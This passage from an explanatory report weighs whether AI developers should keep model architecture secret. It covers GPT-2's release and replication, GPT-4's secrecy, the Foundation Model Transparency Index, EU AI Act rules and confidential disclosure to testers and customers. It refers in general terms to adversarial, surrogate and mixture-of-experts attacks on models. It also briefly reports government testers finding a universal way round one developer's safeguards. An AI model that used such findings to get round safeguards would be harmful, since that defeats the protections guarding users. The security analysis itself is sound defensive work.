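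That connection also makes the agreement less impressive, because several documents with the same advice may reflect the judgement of one fairly small community. OWASP cites *ATLAS* as a reference for #DISCRETE. Besides working on ISO/IEC 27090, OWASP contributed a substantial part of prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems that it expects to appear in early 2027.

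The guides also don't measure how much their advice helps. MITRE gives no references for either disclosure measure, and OWASP cites only other standards and catalogues for #DISCRETE. The reasoning is plausible, but the experiments support keeping the name of a public release secret much better than they support keeping secret the architecture of a model trained from scratch.

### GPT-2 and its replication

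OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known case of a developer withholding a model for safety reasons. OpenAI did not keep the architecture secret, though people often cite the case as proof that secrecy fails. Its paper listed the layer count and width of all four versions, from 12 layers and a width of 768 to 48 layers and a width of 1,600. In February, OpenAI released the weights of the smallest version and withheld those of the larger versions, along with the training data and training code. It did explain that it had gathered the data by following links that Reddit users had shared and others had upvoted.

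OpenAI released the second version in May and the third in August. That month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model, the same size as OpenAI's largest. They had rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description and used about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its largest version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

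The case shows that a published design, a description of the data and some money can be enough to rebuild a model of similar ability within six months. It is weak evidence about whether hiding the architecture would have stopped anyone. GPT-2 closely followed the first GPT, whose design OpenAI had published in 2018, so Gokaslan and Cohen could probably have guessed most of the architecture.

The danger that worried OpenAI also differed from the one Pellworth faces. People could write fake news with any model of similar ability, but the seller wants to fool one particular classifier.

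### What developers have disclosed since GPT-4

OpenAI withheld the architecture of GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes the model as a transformer trained to predict the next token, and gives no details of its size, hardware, training method or data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. It said it planned to share further details with outside parties, who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

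Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition for withholding details of GPT-4, though he expected that to change. He worried that such models were becoming powerful enough to cause great harm, so it would make sense not to show others how to build them. This concern, which had also come up with GPT-2, differs from MITRE's argument that attackers could use the details to fool or corrupt GPT-4 itself.

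In July 2023, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said was GPT-4's design, a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion weights. OpenAI has never confirmed this, and outsiders still have no way to correct any errors in the account. If the account is accurate, the design stayed secret for about four months after GPT-4's release.

Developers of closed models now vary in how much they reveal. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) identifies the models as mixture-of-experts transformers but does not give their size. In August 2025, OpenAI published the number of layers and experts in its open GPT-OSS models but released GPT-5 the same week without those details. When Li estimated the size of GPT-5.5 in 2026, the model's answers to obscure factual questions were still the best evidence available.

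Open-weight developers have less choice about disclosing architecture, because nobody can run a model's weights without knowing how the layers fit together. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model (2024) describes 61 layers with a width of 7,168. Most layers have 256 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one that every token uses. Such developers hold back the training data instead. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

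Open models are also nearly as capable as the best closed ones. In a September 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduces, closed models took the first four places and open models the next four. An attacker who cannot learn how a closed model works can therefore study a model of nearly the same ability whose design is public, though nobody has shown that this similarity in ability makes attacks transfer better.

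### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score large AI developers on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items worth one point each. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

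Four of the items cover the model's basic properties, a detailed description of its architecture, the names of any models it derives from, and the time and computing it needs to complete a specified task. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of these four points. All six were scored on closed models. Anthropic and Writer were the only closed developers to earn any of the four, but they may not have earned the one for architecture.

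A company can score zero even if it has disclosed some information. To earn the point for basic properties, it must disclose the types of input and output, the size, the components and the architecture. Google had named the model family of Gemini 2.5 but not its size, which may be why it scored zero.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, partly because the test became harder. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items, changed another 36 and tightened several requirements. They also added four companies, three of which scored well below average. But some companies had clearly become less open. Only 7 of the 23 companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's fell by 37 points.

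The project also produced some evidence on how easily an attacker could gather scattered details. For the six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues searched public documents both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found information that the people had missed on 13 items per company and missed information that they had found on 8. It did best on how companies distribute and monitor their models. It found almost nothing extra on data, computing and training methods, which Wan and colleagues attribute to these details being in a few long documents. If architecture is similar, a company that wants to withhold it has only a few documents to check. Its job advertisements and its engineers' talks are more scattered, and an agent could search those with little effort.

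### Security and commercial motives

A company that fears attackers will say little about its models, and so will one that fears competitors. The only way to tell the motives apart is to look at whether a company discloses facts that would help one group much more than the other.

Energy use is an example. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ calculations and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about

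C ≈ 6 · N · D

calculations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. AI21's figure gives N · D = 10²³. That fits a model with 50 billion active weights and 2 trillion tokens, or one with 10 billion active weights and 10 trillion tokens. It reveals nothing about the layers, so it would hardly help anyone prepare an attack. A competitor might find it useful for estimating costs.

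Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Security may be part of the reason, since Alecci and colleagues found that attacks worked less well when the surrogate's data came from a different source. Developers also have a legal reason to withhold this information. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

Wan and colleagues mention three explanations from companies that refused to take part in the index: one didn't consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and the third was too busy. None of these explanations is about security. The second is also hard to reconcile with the results, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

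Companies facing similar attackers have not settled on similar disclosure policies, as they might have if disclosure were clearly dangerous. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises transparency, and less on industry-wide incentives. These differences are only weak evidence that disclosure is safe, because companies may not know how much risk they are taking.

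Sometimes neither security nor competition explains a company's decision well. For example, OpenAI wanted the widths of two GPT-3.5 models kept secret, though a width seems to be of little use to attackers or competitors.

Commercial and legal reasons seem to explain much of the secrecy among the largest developers, and Sutskever said this about GPT-4. These reasons are weaker for companies that only use models. Pellworth, for example, sells second-hand goods, and a rival marketplace would gain almost nothing from learning that Pellworth's classifier is a ResNet-50. If Pellworth deleted the blog post, security would be the likelier reason.

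### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document their architecture. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply and includes a standard form for the documentation. The information a developer must disclose depends on who requests it.

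| Recipient | Information about the architecture |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Architecture, number of weights, and the main design choices with the reasons for them, on request |
| Developers who build products on the model | Architecture and number of weights, subject to the protection of trade secrets |
| The public | None required |

The Act requires a public summary of the training data. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of their documentation as well. Officials who receive the documentation must keep trade secrets confidential.

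Even the confidential information can be brief. The code's form recommends about 20 words for the architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. A longer field for design choices is visible to the authorities but not to product developers. The form also has a field for any general-purpose model that the developer started from. The experiments on shared backbones suggest that this entry would be the most useful to an attacker.

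A developer can avoid most of these documentation duties by releasing a model under a free and open-source licence and publishing its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. This exemption does not apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers of less powerful models therefore have a legal incentive to publish the architecture.

Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code's safety and security chapter also give the AI Office a report on each such model, including a high-level description of its architecture. They publish a summary of the report if this is necessary to deal with the risks. The code lets them leave out anything that would weaken their security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

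Companies that signed the code have not been more open about architecture than other companies. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the index, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

These rules would not affect Pellworth's classifier, because it does only one job. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, education and policing. Developers of high-risk systems must give the authorities technical documentation and protect the systems against adversarial examples. Checking photographs of second-hand goods does not appear to be a high-risk use. The law therefore lets Pellworth decide what to disclose in the blog post, and it does not require companies to publish what MITRE advises them to withhold.

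### The costs of secrecy

Outside researchers mostly study the models they can get. The patch attacks on vision transformers came from work on public models. Hayes and colleagues had to modify their own copy of Mixtral to demonstrate the attack on capped experts. A closed model may have the same weakness, but nobody outside the company can run that kind of test on it. Outsiders will probably not find a weakness that exists only in a closed model's design.

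When a company keeps a model's architecture secret, outsiders can still test the model by querying the commercial service, but they can't trace a failure to a component and suggest a repair. They often can't check the company's own tests either. Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish evaluations without enough detail for others to repeat them, and that only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release.

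A more immediate problem for customers is that they may not know whether a published attack applies to the model they use. Suppose Pellworth's chatbot runs on a rented language model, and researchers publish a new version of the attack on capped experts. If the supplier is DeepSeek, Pellworth can check the V3 report, which states that the model never drops tokens to balance its experts, either in training or when answering users. Another company hosting the same weights might run them differently, but Pellworth would at least know what to ask. If the supplier has not even said whether its model is a mixture of experts, Pellworth cannot tell whether the attack is relevant to its chatbot.

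Suppose, hypothetically, that one supplier in five has the weakness, that an attack would cost an affected customer $50,000, and that a precaution costs $5,000. If Pellworth doesn't know whether its supplier has the weakness, it should pay for the precaution, because doing nothing carries an expected loss of $10,000. If suppliers told their customers whether they had the weakness, only the affected fifth would need to pay, and the average cost would fall to $1,000. This would save each customer an average of $4,000 with every new attack paper.

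The problem is worse when a company doesn't say which public model it started from. The buyer of a speech-recognition system can't know whether Nafez and colleagues' noise attack applies to the system unless the supplier names that model, but an attacker can try the few most popular public models.

### Confidential disclosure

Defenders of secrecy can reply that none of this requires telling the public, because a company can inform regulators, customers and chosen researchers in confidence without revealing anything to attackers.

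The reply is strongest for expert testing. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given staff at the US and British governments' AI testing institutes details of how its safeguards were built, including versions it had not yet released. The testers found a way round the safeguards that worked for many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic redesigned that part of the system. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns the safeguards around a model more than the model's layers. Still, a few trusted people with inside knowledge found a serious fault, and the details stayed private. Similarly, under an agreement with OpenAI, Carlini and colleagues published their method but not the GPT-3.5 widths.

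An obvious weakness of such arrangements is that the company chooses the testers. It can avoid the harshest critics and ask for a say over what the testers publish. It also has to know which researchers are worth asking. Two teams independently found the leak of the width, and one had made no arrangement with OpenAI.

Customers are a harder case, because there are so many of them. Suppose each recipient of a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n recipients leaks it is

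1 − 0.99ⁿ

With ten recipients this is about 10 per cent, and with a hundred it is 63 per cent. Kerckhoffs had the same objection to ciphers shared among many people. An attacker can also become a customer. If anyone with a credit card can sign up to build products on a model, a document sent to all such developers is nearly public. This may be why the EU's form requires so little information about the architecture. But Pellworth could not learn from the words "a transformer architecture" whether its supplier caps its experts, so the description hardly helps the customers who receive it.

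A supplier could instead keep the design secret and tell customers whether a particular attack affects them. Software companies already do this with a standard type of notice called VEX, which marks a product as affected by a known flaw, not affected, fixed or under investigation. To answer quickly, a supplier needs a complete list of what went into its model, though it doesn't have to publish the list. MITRE recommends keeping such a list, called an AI bill of materials, partly so that organisations can respond rapidly when someone reports a vulnerability.

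These answers also leak information. If a supplier confirms that the attack on capped experts affects its model, everyone learns that the model is a mixture of experts with a cap. Each yes-or-no answer can reveal up to one bit, so answers to six well-chosen questions could identify one of the 64 architectures that the seller thought plausible for Pellworth. The supplier can limit the damage by fixing the fault before it answers, so that the attack no longer works, although answering "Affected, now fixed" still reveals something about the design.

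Customers would also have to trust the supplier's answer. The researchers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke had tested them in good faith and believed they worked. A supplier that marks its model as "not affected" may be just as mistaken, and if the design is secret, nobody outside the company can check.
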